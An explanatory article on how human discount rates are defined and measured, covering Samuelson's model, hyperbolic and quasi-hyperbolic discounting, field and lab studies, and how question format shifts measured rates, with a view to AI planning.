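# Human discount rates across measurement methods, and what they mean for AI planning

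## What a discount rate is

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a benefit loses value because it comes later. If a person's discount rate is 5 per cent, $105 next year is worth the same to her as $100 today. Economists use discount rates to describe how people save, borrow and look after their health. Governments use them to decide whether the benefits of a railway or a flood barrier over several decades justify its cost now. An AI system that plans on someone's behalf also has to weigh earlier benefits against later ones, even if its designers never specify a rate.

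Researchers have tried for decades to measure people's discount rates, without much agreement. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) reviewed the attempts up to that date in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* and found yearly rates ranging from −6 per cent to infinity. Results differ partly because economists and philosophers use "discount rate" for several different quantities.

### The discounted utility model

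The Scottish economist John Rae, writing in 1834, explained saving by a mixture of motives: concern for one's heirs, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life, and the pull of a pleasure that is there to enjoy right now. A century later the American economist Paul Samuelson squeezed all of this into one number. His discounted utility model, which he set out in a five-page article in 1937, gives the value of a plan, seen from today, as

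U = u(c₀) + D(1)·u(c₁) + D(2)·u(c₂) + …

Here c₀ is what the person consumes this year, c₁ what she consumes next year, and so on. The function u turns a year's consumption into that year's well-being, or utility. The discount function, D(k), is the weight she gives today to well-being k years away. In Samuelson's version, D(k) = 1/(1 + ρ)^k, where the discount rate ρ is the same for every year. The weight on well-being one year away, 1/(1 + ρ), is the discount factor. A rate of 5 per cent means a factor of about 0.952.

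Samuelson did not claim that people behave like this. He called the assumption "completely arbitrary" and disavowed any connection between utility in his model and human welfare. Economists still adopted the model almost at once, though nobody had tested it. Frederick and colleagues attribute its success to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula.

Several of the model's assumptions are strong. The discount rate is the same at every delay and for every good. Frederick and colleagues remark that if people discounted different pleasures at different rates, one would have to speak of "banana time preference" and "vacation time preference". The model also adds up well-being year by year, so a person's enjoyment of an Italian dinner tonight cannot depend on whether she ate Italian last night. It cannot represent someone who likes to save the best for last or space out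 her treats, though neither preference is an obvious mistake.

### Three discount functions

Samuelson's discount function is exponential. Each further year of delay takes the same percentage off whatever value is left.

Under a hyperbolic function, the discount rate falls as the delay grows. The simplest version, from the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur, is D(k) = 1/(1 + αk), where α sets the steepness. With α = 0.2, the discount rate is 20 per cent for the first year, 6.7 per cent for the eleventh and 1.8 per cent for the fifty-first. Researchers turned to hyperbolic functions because the rates they computed from people's answers tended to be lower for long delays than for short ones.

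The quasi-hyperbolic function is a compromise that is easier to calculate with. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), took it from earlier work on altruism between generations and applied it to one person's saving. The weights on successive years are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, ... Here δ is a yearly discount factor close to 1 (in the Ramsey equation below, the same letter stands for a rate), and β reduces the weight of everything that is not immediate by the same proportion. Laibson's illustration uses β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99. The first year of waiting then cuts the weight from 1 to 0.594, a discount rate of 68 per cent, and each later year has a rate of about 1 per cent.

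The weights below follow from the formulas. Each is the value today of one unit of well-being at the stated delay.

| Discount function | 1 year | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 3% a year | 0.971 | 0.744 | 0.228 |
| Exponential, 20% a year | 0.833 | 0.162 | 0.0001 |
| Hyperbolic, α = 0.2 | 0.833 | 0.333 | 0.091 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 0.594 | 0.543 | 0.363 |

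The two middle rows give the same value for a benefit one year away, but their values for a benefit fifty years away differ by a factor of more than 800. Measuring people over one year therefore cannot show which row describes them, and anyone who extends the result to fifty years has to guess. The person in the quasi-hyperbolic row is the most impatient in the table at one year and the most patient at fifty.

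### From an answer to a rate

Researchers can't observe a discount function directly, so they take a person's choice or answer and calculate the rate that would make the two options being compared equally good. The result is an implicit discount rate, and the calculation gives a number whatever the person's reasons were.

A discount rate is easiest to calculate when only two dates are involved. If a person judges 100 units now equal to 120 units in a year, then 100 = 120/(1 + ρ), and ρ is 20 per cent. When the benefit arrives in instalments, finding the rate takes some trial and error. Frederick and colleagues give the example of someone who is indifferent between a cheap appliance and an efficient one that costs $100 more but saves $20 of electricity a year for ten years. The savings total $200 before discounting. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, they are worth about $123 today, which is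 more than the extra $100, and at 20 per cent they are worth only about $84. They are worth exactly $100 at 15.1 per cent, so that is the person's discount rate.

If a person is indifferent between two payments, a researcher can calculate her discount rate, but if she prefers one, the choice only gives a bound on it. For example, if she takes 100 today over 120 in a year, her rate is at least 20 per cent. To estimate it more precisely, the researcher has to offer more choices with different amounts, or ask her what amount would make the two options equally attractive, a procedure known as matching.

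Researchers have to convert answers about short delays into a yearly rate, and there is more than one way to do it. In a 1981 experiment by the economist Richard Thaler, the median respondent wanted $20 in a month in place of $15 now. Frederick and colleagues report this as 345 per cent a year, which is correct if the discounting is continuous. Compounding the monthly rate of 33 per cent over twelve months, the method that gives 20 per cent in the example of the 100 and 120 units, turns the same answer into about 3,060 per cent. *Measuring Time Preferences*, a later review by Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019), defines the rate by a logarithm, which corresponds to the continuous version and gives 18 per cent for the person with the 100 and 120 units. The gap is small enough to ignore at ordinary rates, but at the high rates common in experiments with short delays, two studies can report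 rates that differ tenfold for identical behaviour.

A rate of zero means that the date makes no difference: 100 units in a year are as good as 100 now. A negative rate means that the person prefers to wait for a reward. At −6 per cent, 94 units in a year are as good to her as 100 today, perhaps because she enjoys looking forward to things. For losses, a negative rate means that she would rather have them sooner, such as paying a bill or suffering a pain today instead of putting it off. An infinite rate means a discount factor of zero, so no later reward, however large, could make up for giving up the one on offer now. Yearly rates can be enormous even when a person's preferences aren't very strange. If someone finds $10 today and $20 tomorrow equally attractive, compounding her daily rate over a year gives a discount factor of 1 divided by a number with 110 digits.

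### Money, well-being and consumption

Most experiments produce an implicit discount rate on money, which describes how many later dollars a person wants in place of a dollar now.

Pure time preference is the narrower tendency to give less weight to well-being only because it comes later. It can differ widely from the rate implied by choices about money. Suppose a person cares equally about her well-being this year and next, but thinks there is a one-in-six chance that the experimenter will never pay. She will ask for $120 next year in place of $100 today, because five-sixths of 120 is 100. Her implicit rate on money is 20 per cent and her pure time preference is zero. People have many other reasons for wanting money early that are unrelated to pure time preference. Neither quantity is an interest rate, which, as Cohen and colleagues point out, is what savings earn or borrowing costs.

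Governments work with yet another quantity, the social discount rate on consumption. It describes how much less an extra pound of consumption is worth to society if it arrives a year later. Economists usually build it up from the Ramsey equation:

r = δ + ηg

The equation is named after Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who published a theory of optimal saving in 1928, though Beard and Kaczmarek note in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that it does not appear in his paper. Here r is the social discount rate, δ is now the rate of pure time preference, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. If η is 1, a person who consumes twice as much gets half as much well-being from one more pound.

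For years the British Treasury set δ at 0.5 per cent, η at 1 and g at 2 per cent. When consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, an extra pound next year goes to someone 2 per cent richer and adds about 2 per cent less well-being than a pound today. Adding 0.5 per cent for pure time preference gives an r of 2.5 per cent. The Treasury then added one percentage point for the risk of catastrophe to reach 3.5 per cent, its standard rate for projects of up to thirty years.

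University of York (2026) reports that the government has just lowered that figure to 3 per cent, following Freeman and Groom (2026), *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury. Freeman and Groom left δ at 0.5 per cent, lowered g to 1.5 per cent and raised η to 1.25. They then subtracted half a point for the chance of rare economic disasters, which gave 1.875 per cent. After comparing this result with government bond yields, a survey and international practice, they settled on 2 per cent and added one point for the risk that an ordinary project carries. The change raises the present value of a £1 million benefit in thirty years' time from about £356,000 to about £412,000.

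Pure time preference stayed at half a point when the rate changed from 3.5 to 3. A government that set δ to zero would count well-being in thirty years the same as well-being today, but it would still discount consumption if it expected people to grow richer. If it expected them to grow poorer, the same equation would give a negative rate. Broome (1994), in *Discounting the Future*, thinks that much of the quarrel between economists and philosophers comes from missing this distinction. Economists typically discount commodities, the things people buy and sell, but philosophers take them to be discounting people's well-being, which many philosophers find objectionable. One can consistently discount commodities without discounting well-being. Whether δ should be zero is an ethical question that calculations about growth can't settle.

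### Two kinds of inconsistency

A time-inconsistent person plans one thing for a later date and prefers another when the date arrives. In the lecture *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Laibson (2010) gives the example of choosing between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute massage in an hour, and then between a 15-minute massage a week from now and a 20-minute massage an hour after that. Someone who picks the short massage today but the long one for next week will want to change her booking when next week comes, if her tastes stay the same.

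An exponential discounter with a fixed rate never has this problem, because the relative weight of two dates depends only on the gap between them and so stays the same as both draw nearer. Cohen and colleagues show that, among people whose discount function does not change with the calendar, only exponential discounters are time-consistent. But an exponential discounter whose rate changes, say from 5 per cent this year to 10 per cent next year, will also abandon her plans. Many experiments ask about the near pair and the distant pair on the same day. Concluding from the answers that people would switch when the distant date arrived requires assuming that their discount function stays the same in the meantime.

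Procedural inconsistency means giving different discount rates for the same trade-off depending on how the question is asked, even if no time passes between questions. Frederick and colleagues describe an experiment by Shane Frederick and Daniel Read in which respondents named the amount in thirty years that would be as good as $100 today. The median answer was $10,000. When the task was to name the amount today that would be as good as $100 in thirty years, the median answer was $50. The first answer makes a dollar in thirty years worth 1 cent today and the second makes it worth 50 cents, which correspond to yearly discount rates of 16.6 per cent and 2.3 per cent.

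Either failing can occur without the other. Ana and Ben are two invented people who illustrate this, and a dollar counts as a unit of well-being to keep the sums short.

Ana discounts quasi-hyperbolically, with Laibson's β of 0.6 and δ of 0.99. She is procedurally consistent, because her rate is 68 per cent whether she is asked what amount in a year is as good as $100 today ($168) or what amount today is as good as $168 in a year ($100). She is then offered a choice between $100 in five years and $120 in six. These are worth about $57 and $68 to her today, so she plans to wait for the $120. Five years later she can have the $100 immediately, and the $120, still a year away, is worth only $71 to her, so she takes the $100.

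Ben discounts exponentially, but his annual rate is 16.6 per cent when he has to name a later amount and 2.3 per cent when he has to name an earlier one. He is offered a choice between $100 in five years and $110 in six. If he first works out what he would need in year six to match the $100, he gets $116.60, so the $110 looks too small. If he first works out what the $110 is worth in year five, he gets about $107.50, so he prefers to wait. Because he discounts exponentially, he will make the same choice in five years' time as he does today, provided the question is worded the same way.

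Someone planning for Ana has to choose between what she wants now and what she will want in five years, but can at least find out both. Ben has both discount rates on the same afternoon, so waiting five years will not help a planner choose between them.

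## The range of rates measured in people

Frederick and colleagues collected every study they could find that reported a discount rate or gave enough data to compute one easily. They found 42, published from 1978 to 2002. They plotted the yearly discount factors against the year of publication and found that the results were not converging over time, unlike measurements of a physical quantity such as the speed of light. Most of the discount factors were well below 1, which means that most of the discount rates were high.

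Eight of the 42 studies used decisions from ordinary life. Hausman studied purchases of air conditioners, Gately studied purchases of refrigerators, and Moore and Viscusi studied the wages workers accept for dangerous jobs. Pleeter and Warner (2001), in *The Personal Discount Rate*, analysed the choices of American military personnel whom the government was paying to leave.

The other 34 were experiments, 25 of them with hypothetical rewards. Thaler asked people what later sum would match a prize today. Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, asked how much people would pay to get or avoid something at a given date, a method called pricing. Redelmeier and Heller had people rate how good or bad a health outcome would be at different dates. Pender offered real rice, Kirby and Marakovic offered real money after waits of days or weeks, and van der Pol and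 Cairns asked about health several years ahead. The table gives the review's rates for these ten studies.

| Study | Good | Procedure | Delay | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loewenstein, 1987 | money and pain | pricing, hypothetical | none to 10 years | −6% to 212% |
| Redelmeier and Heller, 1993 | health | rating, hypothetical | 1 day to 10 years | 0% |
| Moore and Viscusi, 1990 | years of life | real choice of job | not defined | 2% |
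| van der Pol and Cairns, 2001 | health | choice, hypothetical | 2 to 15 years | 6% to 9% |
| Pender, 1996 | rice | real choice | 7 months to 2 years | 26% to 69% |
| Pleeter and Warner, 2001 | money | real choice | none to 22 years | 0% to 71% |
| Hausman, 1979 | money (air conditioners) | real choice | not defined | 5% to 89% |
| Gately, 1980 | money (refrigerators) | real choice | not defined | 45% to 300% |
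| Thaler, 1981 | money | matching, hypothetical | 1 month to 10 years | 7% to 345% |
| Kirby and Marakovic, 1995 | money | matching, real | 3 to 29 days | 3,678% to infinity |

(The review gives Thaler's shortest delay as three months, but the 345 per cent comes from a question about one month.)

Much of the spread in rates is associated with the length of the delay. Nine of the 42 studies have rates above 300 per cent. Eight of these asked about waits of three months or less, and the ninth has no defined delay. Six studies asked only about delays of two years or more, and all their rates fall between 0 and 31 per cent. But Cairns was an author of five of the six, so their agreement may partly reflect one group's methods. Collins, in *Exponential discounting anomalies*, points to the same pattern in the review's plots, where discount factors rise with the time horizon, but the relationship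 disappears if one leaves out studies with horizons of a year or less.

### Turning short waits into yearly rates

Part of the range comes from converting rates measured over short waits into annual rates. Suppose someone wants 1 per cent extra for waiting three days, so that $101 on Thursday is as good to her as $100 on Monday. A year contains about 122 such waits. Compounding 1 per cent over all of them multiplies the original sum by 3.36, which is a discount rate of 236 per cent a year. If she wants 10 per cent extra, the sum grows by a factor of more than 100,000 and her annual rate is about 11 million per cent.

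The lowest rate that the review lists for Kirby and Marakovic, 3,678 per cent a year, equals 1 per cent a day compounded. Their rewards included $21 and their delays included a week. At that rate, $21 in a week is worth $19.59 now. Someone who gives up $1.41 to have the money today isn't behaving very strangely, but her yearly rate is thousands of per cent.

When we compound a three-day premium into an annual rate, we assume that the person would want the same premium again for every three days of the year. She may instead want a fixed sum for having to wait at all. If she is indifferent between $20 now and $21 later, however long the wait, her annual rate is about 37,700 per cent for a three-day wait, 81 per cent for thirty days and 5 per cent for a year. Her place in the table would therefore depend on which waits the experimenter asked about, from near the top if they were all short to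 near the bottom if the only wait was a year.

Thaler's results show that this cannot be the whole explanation. In place of $15 now, his median respondent wanted $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years. The one-year answer needs no extrapolation, and it still gives a yearly rate of 233 per cent (120 per cent with continuous compounding). So some people state very high rates even over a whole year, at least for a small hypothetical prize.

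Nearly all of the discounting in these answers happens early. The sum only doubles between year one and year ten, a rate of 8 per cent a year. Collins reports another set of answers from the same study, in which $15 now was worth as much as $30 in three months, $60 in a year or $100 in three years. Thaler's continuously compounded annual rates for these are 277, 139 and 63 per cent.

### Rates below zero

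The review's lowest rate, −6 per cent, comes from an experiment with thirty undergraduates. Loewenstein asked them for the most they would pay now to get or avoid five things: gaining $4, losing $4, losing $1,000, a painful but non-lethal electric shock, and a kiss from the film star of their choice. Each could happen immediately or after three hours, a day, three days, a year or ten years.

The students discounted money in the usual way, giving less weight to later gains and losses. They valued the kiss most when it was three days away. On average, they would pay 1.84 times as much to avoid a shock in ten years as to avoid one now. Spread over ten years, that is a discount factor of about 1.06 a year, or a discount rate of about −6 per cent.

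Loewenstein also asked 37 people what they would charge to clean 100 hamster cages, a three-hour job. They would be paid immediately, regardless of when the work was due. On average, they wanted $30 to do it in the coming week and $37 to do it in a year. Only two asked for less to do it later. If the wage measures how bad the chore seems today, the discount rate is about −19 per cent a year, well below the official bottom of the range.

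These were hypothetical questions put to small groups, but Loewenstein cites earlier experiments with real shocks, which had similar results. In one of them, even rats tended to choose an immediate shock over a slightly later one.

His explanation is that people enjoy looking forward to a pleasure and suffer from dreading a pain, and that both feelings count as part of their well-being now. In his model a person discounts all future well-being at an ordinary positive rate ρ, including the well-being she gets from anticipation. Delay reduces the value of the kiss itself but adds days of looking forward to it. She gains by putting a pleasure off at least a little if

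(v/f)·(1 − e^(−fL)) > 1 − e^(−ρL)

where L is how long the pleasure lasts, v is how vividly she can imagine it, and f is how quickly anticipation weakens as the event moves further away. The left side is what a little more waiting adds in anticipation, and the right side is what it costs in discounting. For a pleasure that lasts only a moment, both sides are almost proportional to L and the condition reduces to v > ρ. For one that goes on for a very long time it becomes v > f, which is harder to meet because Loewenstein assumes that f is larger than ρ. The model therefore predicts that people will save up brief, vivid pleasures and hurry brief, vivid pains, but will always put off a lasting harm such as the loss of a leg.

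On this account, the students' pure time preference could be positive even though their implicit discount rate on the shock was −6 per cent. A planner who treated the −6 per cent as pure time preference would conclude that the students cared more about their well-being in ten years than about their well-being today, when they may have disliked the thought of waiting ten years for a shock.

The model also accounts for a pattern that discounted utility rules out. Of 37 undergraduates, 84 per cent preferred a dinner at a fancy French restaurant next weekend to the same dinner this weekend. Loewenstein then added a lobster dinner on the weekend after next to both options, and 57 per cent chose to have the French dinner this weekend. In the discounted utility model, the lobster dinner adds the same utility to both options, so it cannot change which one a person prefers. But for someone who enjoys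 anticipation, looking forward to the lobster already makes next weekend more pleasant, so she has more reason to have the French dinner this weekend.

### Appliances and dangerous jobs

According to Frederick and colleagues, the discount rates that researchers inferred from people's purchases of household appliances were far above market interest rates and differed widely between products. Hausman estimated 17 to 20 per cent for air conditioners. Gately estimated 45 to 300 per cent for refrigerators, depending on the electricity cost he assumed. In 1987, Ruderman, Levine and McMahon found 102 per cent for gas water heaters, 138 per cent for freezers and 243 per cent for electric water heaters.

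At a discount rate of 20 per cent, a buyer will pay $100 more for an appliance that lasts ten years if it saves her at least $24 a year. At 243 per cent, it must save her at least $243 a year, enough to recover the extra $100 in about five months. The same households are unlikely to have been this much more impatient when buying water heaters than when buying air conditioners.

Shoppers may not have known what the efficient model would save, or may not have believed the label. They may have been unable to convert kilowatt-hours into dollars, or suspected that the model was less reliable. Any of these would raise the implicit rate without reflecting how buyers weigh the future. Loewenstein adds that the buyer feels the price of an appliance immediately, as a single payment, while its running cost is a small part of each monthly bill she would get anyway.

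Shortage of cash is another possible explanation. Hausman found a discount rate of 39 per cent for households earning under $10,000 and 8.9 per cent for those earning $25,000 to $35,000, as one would expect if poorer buyers could not afford the more expensive machine. But when Houston asked people in 1983 whether they would buy a hypothetical energy-saving device, income made no statistically significant difference to their rates.

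Studies of dangerous jobs give much lower rates. A worker who takes a risky job for better pay trades some expected years of life for money now, and the trade looks better the more she discounts those years. Viscusi and Moore first estimated a rate of about 11 per cent on future years of life from one set of data on such jobs. Using different statistical methods on the same data, they later got about 2 per cent, a change by a factor of about five, and then a range of 1 to 14 per cent. Economists who fit models of lifetime saving to household data mostly get between 4 and 14 per cent. The review discusses these estimates but leaves them out of its table. Frederick and colleagues warn that they often depend heavily on the models' assumptions.

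### The military lump sum

The study by Pleeter and Warner avoids several of these problems. After the Cold War, the US Department of Defense set out to cut its active force from about 1.9 million people to 1.5 million and offered mid-career personnel money to leave. According to *Discount Rate Analysis for Blended Retirement System Lump Sum Payments* (Horowitz, Tate and Warner, 2017), those who left could take either an annuity that ran for twice as many years as they had served or a lump sum equal to six years of annuity payments.

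Frederick and colleagues give the example of an enlisted service member leaving the military at rank E-5 after nine years, who could take $22,283 at once or $3,714 a year for eighteen years. The annuity adds up to $66,852, three times the lump sum. In general, the two options had the same present value at a discount rate of 17.5 per cent, so anyone with a lower rate should have taken the annuity. At the interest rates of the time, about 7 per cent, the eighteen payments were worth at least $37,000. Over half of the officers and over 90 per cent of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum, which saved the government $1.7 billion.

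Frederick and colleagues find the study particularly compelling because more than 60,000 people made this choice, the sums were large, and those choosing had little reason to doubt that the government would pay. Inflation explains some of the result, because the annuity was not adjusted for it. Prices had risen by 4.2 per cent a year over the previous four years. If that continued, a break-even rate of 17.5 per cent would be about 12.8 per cent in real terms, still far above what savings earned.

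Each choice only puts a bound on a person's rate, so Pleeter and Warner had to estimate how individual rates varied with age, education, race, sex, number of dependants and other characteristics. Their estimates range from 0 to over 30 per cent, and the review's table goes as high as 71 per cent. The average is also uncertain. Horowitz and colleagues put it at 12 to 13 per cent after inflation, but in the same report they put officers above 10 per cent and enlisted personnel above 30 per cent. Both statements can be true only if at least 85 per cent of the leavers were officers, which is hard to believe.

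### Later evidence from the same employer

Simon, Warner and Pleeter (2015), in *Discounting, Cognition, and Financial Awareness*, studied a second choice that the American military gave its members. People who had joined after 1986 were due a less generous pension than their predecessors. Between 2001 and 2007, those reaching their fifteenth year of service could switch to the older pension, or keep the newer one and receive $30,000 immediately. Their choices implied discount rates of about 7 per cent for enlisted personnel and between 2 and 4.3 per cent for officers.

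The rates were much lower than in the earlier study, even though the employer was the same, the money was again real, and two of the three researchers had worked on both studies. Horowitz and colleagues think the circumstances of the first choice explain the gap. The government announced the earlier programme suddenly, during a recession, to people who were about to lose their salaries and might need cash to live on. People making the pension choice had years of warning and did not have to leave their jobs.

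They suspect that even 7 per cent is too high. A third of the enlisted people in the later data were putting money into a federal savings plan, on average more than 6 per cent of their basic pay, with no matching contribution from the government. The plan had been earning 3 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and someone with a discount rate above that would have little reason to join. This is good evidence that the third who saved had low discount rates, but it doesn't show how patient the other two-thirds were.

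One later study suggests that large real stakes are not enough to make estimates agree, since two choices by members of the same armed forces gave average real rates of roughly 12 and 6 per cent. A single study cannot show whether the field has converged since 2002.

That difference soon mattered for military pensions. In the National Defense Authorization Act for 2016, Congress let future military retirees exchange part of their pension up to the age of 67 for a lump sum. It told the Secretary of Defense to calculate the sum using the average personal discount rates of military personnel, so the more impatient soldiers were judged to be, the less they would get. For a retiree giving up $10,000 a year for 23 years, the lump sum would be about $76,000 at 12.2 per cent, the average that Horowitz and colleagues take from the 1990s programme, and about $126,000 at 5.7 per cent, their average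 from the pension choice.

The Department set a real rate of 6.99 per cent by adding roughly four percentage points to an average of corporate bond yields. At that rate, the same retiree would receive about $113,000. Federal law required private pension plans to use bond yields without the added points. Their rate at the time was less than 2 per cent after inflation, which would have given her more than $180,000.

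## How the way of asking changes the rate

The studies in the table above differ in the good offered, the delay and the people asked, so they can't show how much of the spread in rates comes from how the question was asked. To measure that, a researcher has to offer the same good after the same delay and change only the way of asking.

Experimenters commonly use four elicitation procedures. Here each is applied to a restaurant voucher.

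| Procedure | Sample question | How the researcher gets a rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Would you rather have a $100 voucher today or a $120 voucher in a year? | Each choice gives a bound, and further choices narrow it |
| Matching | How large would a voucher in a year have to be to be as good as a $100 voucher today? | One answer gives an exact rate |
| Pricing | What is the most you would pay today for a $100 voucher that becomes valid in a year? | Compare with the price of a voucher that is valid today |
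| Rating | How attractive is a $100 voucher that becomes valid in a year, from 0 to 10? | Compare with the rating of a voucher that is valid today |

If people rate the immediate voucher at 8 and the later one at 6, the discount factor is 0.75 and the discount rate is 33 per cent.

As Frederick and colleagues point out, people doing choice or matching tasks always see two dates. In pricing and rating tasks, a researcher can show the early voucher to one group and the late voucher to another, so nobody compares dates. But if people had a settled discount rate and answered carefully, all four procedures should recover it.

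### Lists of choices and blanks to fill in

*How to measure time preferences* (Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) compared matching with two forms of choice. In the first study, 516 people imagined that their city would either pay each citizen a $300 rebate now or invest the money and pay a different amount in one, ten or fifty years. The matching group filled in the later amount that would be as good as $300 now. A second group chose from each pair in a fixed list, in which the later amount went as high as $85,000. A third group used a "staircase", in which a computer showed them one pair at a time and picked each new pair based on their earlier answers. The researchers dropped 200 people who failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions.

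The second study used 276 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. It dropped the story about the city, asked about delays of six months, one year and ten years, and capped the later amounts on the list at $10,000. Both studies also included questions about a loss instead of a gain.

The researchers fitted the simple hyperbolic function to each person's answers. Its parameter α equals the discount rate over the first year, so a person with an α of 0.75 values $300 now as much as $525 in a year.

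| Median α | Matching | Fixed list | Staircase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, gains | 0.75 | 1.59 | 2.55 |
| Study 2, gains | 1.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Study 1, losses | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Study 2, losses | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

For gains, the fixed list gave about twice the rate of matching in the first study and about half in the second. Hardisty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the range of offers. People who see $85,000 on a list may conclude that holding out for a large sum is reasonable. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, the list offered between $230 and $410 in a year instead of $250 today, and the median α was only 0.28. Someone who turned down even the $410 had a rate above 64 per cent, but the researchers couldn't tell how far above.

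The range of offers can explain why the rates from the lists fell from the first study to the second, but not why the matching rates more than doubled, because people who were matching saw no offers. The two studies also differed in their participants, their delays and the story about the city, and any of these could have raised the matching rates.

The first study allows a cleaner test, because everyone in it answered the questions twice, once by matching and once by choosing. People who chose first gave higher rates in the matching task than people who matched first, even though both groups filled in the same blanks and only the order of the tasks differed.

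Hardisty and colleagues also tested which procedure best predicted real behaviour. At the end of each study, participants chose between $100 immediately and $200 in a year, knowing that the researchers would pay one or two of them at random. In the first study, discount rates for gains correlated with this choice at 0.68 when measured with the fixed list, 0.32 with the staircase and only 0.07 with matching. In the second study, where the payment was a gift certificate, the correlations were similar, at 0.38, 0.37 and 0.42.

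The second study also asked about eighteen other behaviours, including smoking, flossing, saving and paying off credit cards. Across all nineteen outcomes, rates from the two choice methods correlated with behaviour at about 0.18 on average, and rates from matching at about 0.10. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for roughly 3 per cent of the variation between people. Choice methods did much better on some questions about money. The staircase rate for gains, for example, correlated at 0.52 with paying credit cards in full, compared with 0.12 for the matching rate.

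Hardisty and colleagues therefore recommend choice methods for predicting behaviour, and matching for researchers who want to avoid influencing the answers or need an exact figure quickly. But predicting behaviour is a weak test of whether a rate is correct, because the correlations between measured rates and behaviour would stay the same if every person's measured rate doubled.

Nearly all of these questions were hypothetical. Frederick and colleagues found only two studies that had compared discounting of real and hypothetical rewards. Kirby and Marakovic found that people discounted hypothetical money less. Coller and Williams found the same difference in the raw answers, but it was no longer reliable once they allowed for other differences between the groups. Frederick and colleagues concluded that there was no clear evidence either way.

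### Which number is left blank

A trade between two dated rewards involves two amounts and two dates, and a researcher can leave any one of these four numbers blank for people to fill in. Frederick and Read's experiment left one of the amounts blank. People wanted $10,000 in thirty years in place of $100 today, a rate of 16.6 per cent, but $50 today in place of $100 in thirty years, a rate of 2.3 per cent. If they had applied the higher rate to both questions, they would have asked for only $1 today, not $50. If they had applied the lower rate to both, they would have asked for $200 in thirty years, not $10,000.

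Peter Roelofsma asked one group in the Netherlands how much compensation they would want if a bicycle they had bought arrived nine months late, and the median answer was 250 florins. He asked another group how long they would wait for the bicycle in return for 250 florins, and the mean answer was three weeks. Frederick and colleagues calculate that the second group's discount rate was twelve times as high. That figure is rough because it compares a median with a mean. If a few patient people pulled the mean up, the typical person would have waited less than three weeks and the real gap would be larger.

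In matching tasks, many people seem to use a rule of thumb instead of consulting a preference. According to Frederick and colleagues, when people are asked what amount in n years would equal $100 today, a very common answer is $100 times n. Respondents also favour round multiples, usually of two or ten. Someone who multiplies by the number of years would ask for $200 in two years, $1,000 in ten and $3,000 in thirty. Her annual discount rates would be 41, 26 and 12 per cent. They fall with the delay, as a hyperbolic discounter's would, but only because she multiplied by the number of years.

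### Judging one date at a time

In *Frames of Mind in Intertemporal Choice* (1988), Loewenstein compared people who valued a reward at one date with people who valued a change of date. He asked two groups of students what they would pay for a $100 gift certificate at a restaurant of their choice. One group could use it immediately, and the other only after six months. Their prices did not differ significantly, which suggests that they hardly discounted the later meal. But when he asked about changing the date, students with the later certificate would pay $10 to use it six months earlier, and students with the immediate one wanted $23 to wait six months.

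Suppose a certificate valid today was worth $80 to participants. The discount rate is 31 per cent a year if a six-month wait lowers that value by $10, and 97 per cent if it lowers it by $23. The two groups' prices for the certificates themselves implied a rate close to zero.

Loewenstein found the same asymmetry with video recorders. People who expected to get one in a year would pay $54 on average to have it now, but people who expected it now wanted $126 to wait a year. His explanation is that people compare each offer with what they already expect, which is their reference point. A delay then feels like a loss and an earlier delivery like a gain, and losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. The asymmetry reverses for payments, where people demanded more to pay early than they would give to pay late.

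Reference points explain the gap between $10 and $23, but not why the timing made so little difference when each student judged only one certificate. The simplest explanation is that students who saw only one date didn't think much about it. It is hard to say which answer is more accurate, because students who compare two dates may give time more importance than it will have when they eat, and those who see only one may forget to consider the wait.

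### Dividing the wait and naming the date

Even the best-known finding in this research, that people discount longer delays at lower rates, may depend on how researchers ask. Suppose a study finds a rate of 60 per cent for a wait of three months and 30 per cent for a wait of a year. The year ends later, so the person may be more patient about the distant future, as hyperbolic discounting assumes. But the year is also a longer interval, and people may discount less per month when they consider many months together.

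Read (2001), in *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?*, separated these explanations by measuring discounting over two years and over each of the three eight-month intervals within them. People discounted more in total over the three short intervals than over the single long one, which he calls subadditive discounting. The rate was about the same in all three short intervals, so there was no sign that people were more patient about later periods. All three of his experiments showed the same pattern.

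An invented example shows how large such an effect could be. A woman wants 20 per cent extra for waiting eight months, whether the wait begins now, in eight months or in sixteen. Compounded over the three intervals, this makes $100 now worth as much to her as $172.80 in two years, a discount rate of 31 per cent a year. When asked about the two years directly, she says $150, a rate of 22 per cent. A researcher who asked her about eight months and then about two years would mistake her for a hyperbolic discounter, even though she wants the same percentage for an eight-month wait whenever it begins.

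Read's experiments used choices. Read and Roelofsma (2003), in *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting*, found strong evidence of the same effect with matching. They also found weak evidence that people became more patient about later periods, but thought subadditive discounting alone might explain all their results.

Something similar happens with probabilities. Frederick and colleagues mention that people give a higher total probability to death by accident when they judge fire, drowning and falls separately than when they judge it as a whole. People may overestimate each part when they consider it alone.

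Subadditive discounting doesn't account for all the evidence of hyperbolic discounting. Some people prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. The payments in each pair are one day apart, so the length of the interval can't explain why these people switch. For decisions made from the present, such as how much to save for a date thirty years away, the two accounts can predict the same choices. But a hyperbolic discounter will be tempted to abandon her plan later, while someone who discounts subadditively, with the same rate for every eight-month interval, need not be.

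Rates also depend on whether the question names a delay, such as "in 7 months", or a date, such as "on November 5th". In experiments, people were more patient when they saw the date. The effect appeared in both choice and matching tasks, and with real money. When the experimenters gave both descriptions, people answered much as they did with the delay alone. Rates fell with longer waits only when the question gave a delay.

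### Dinners in sequence

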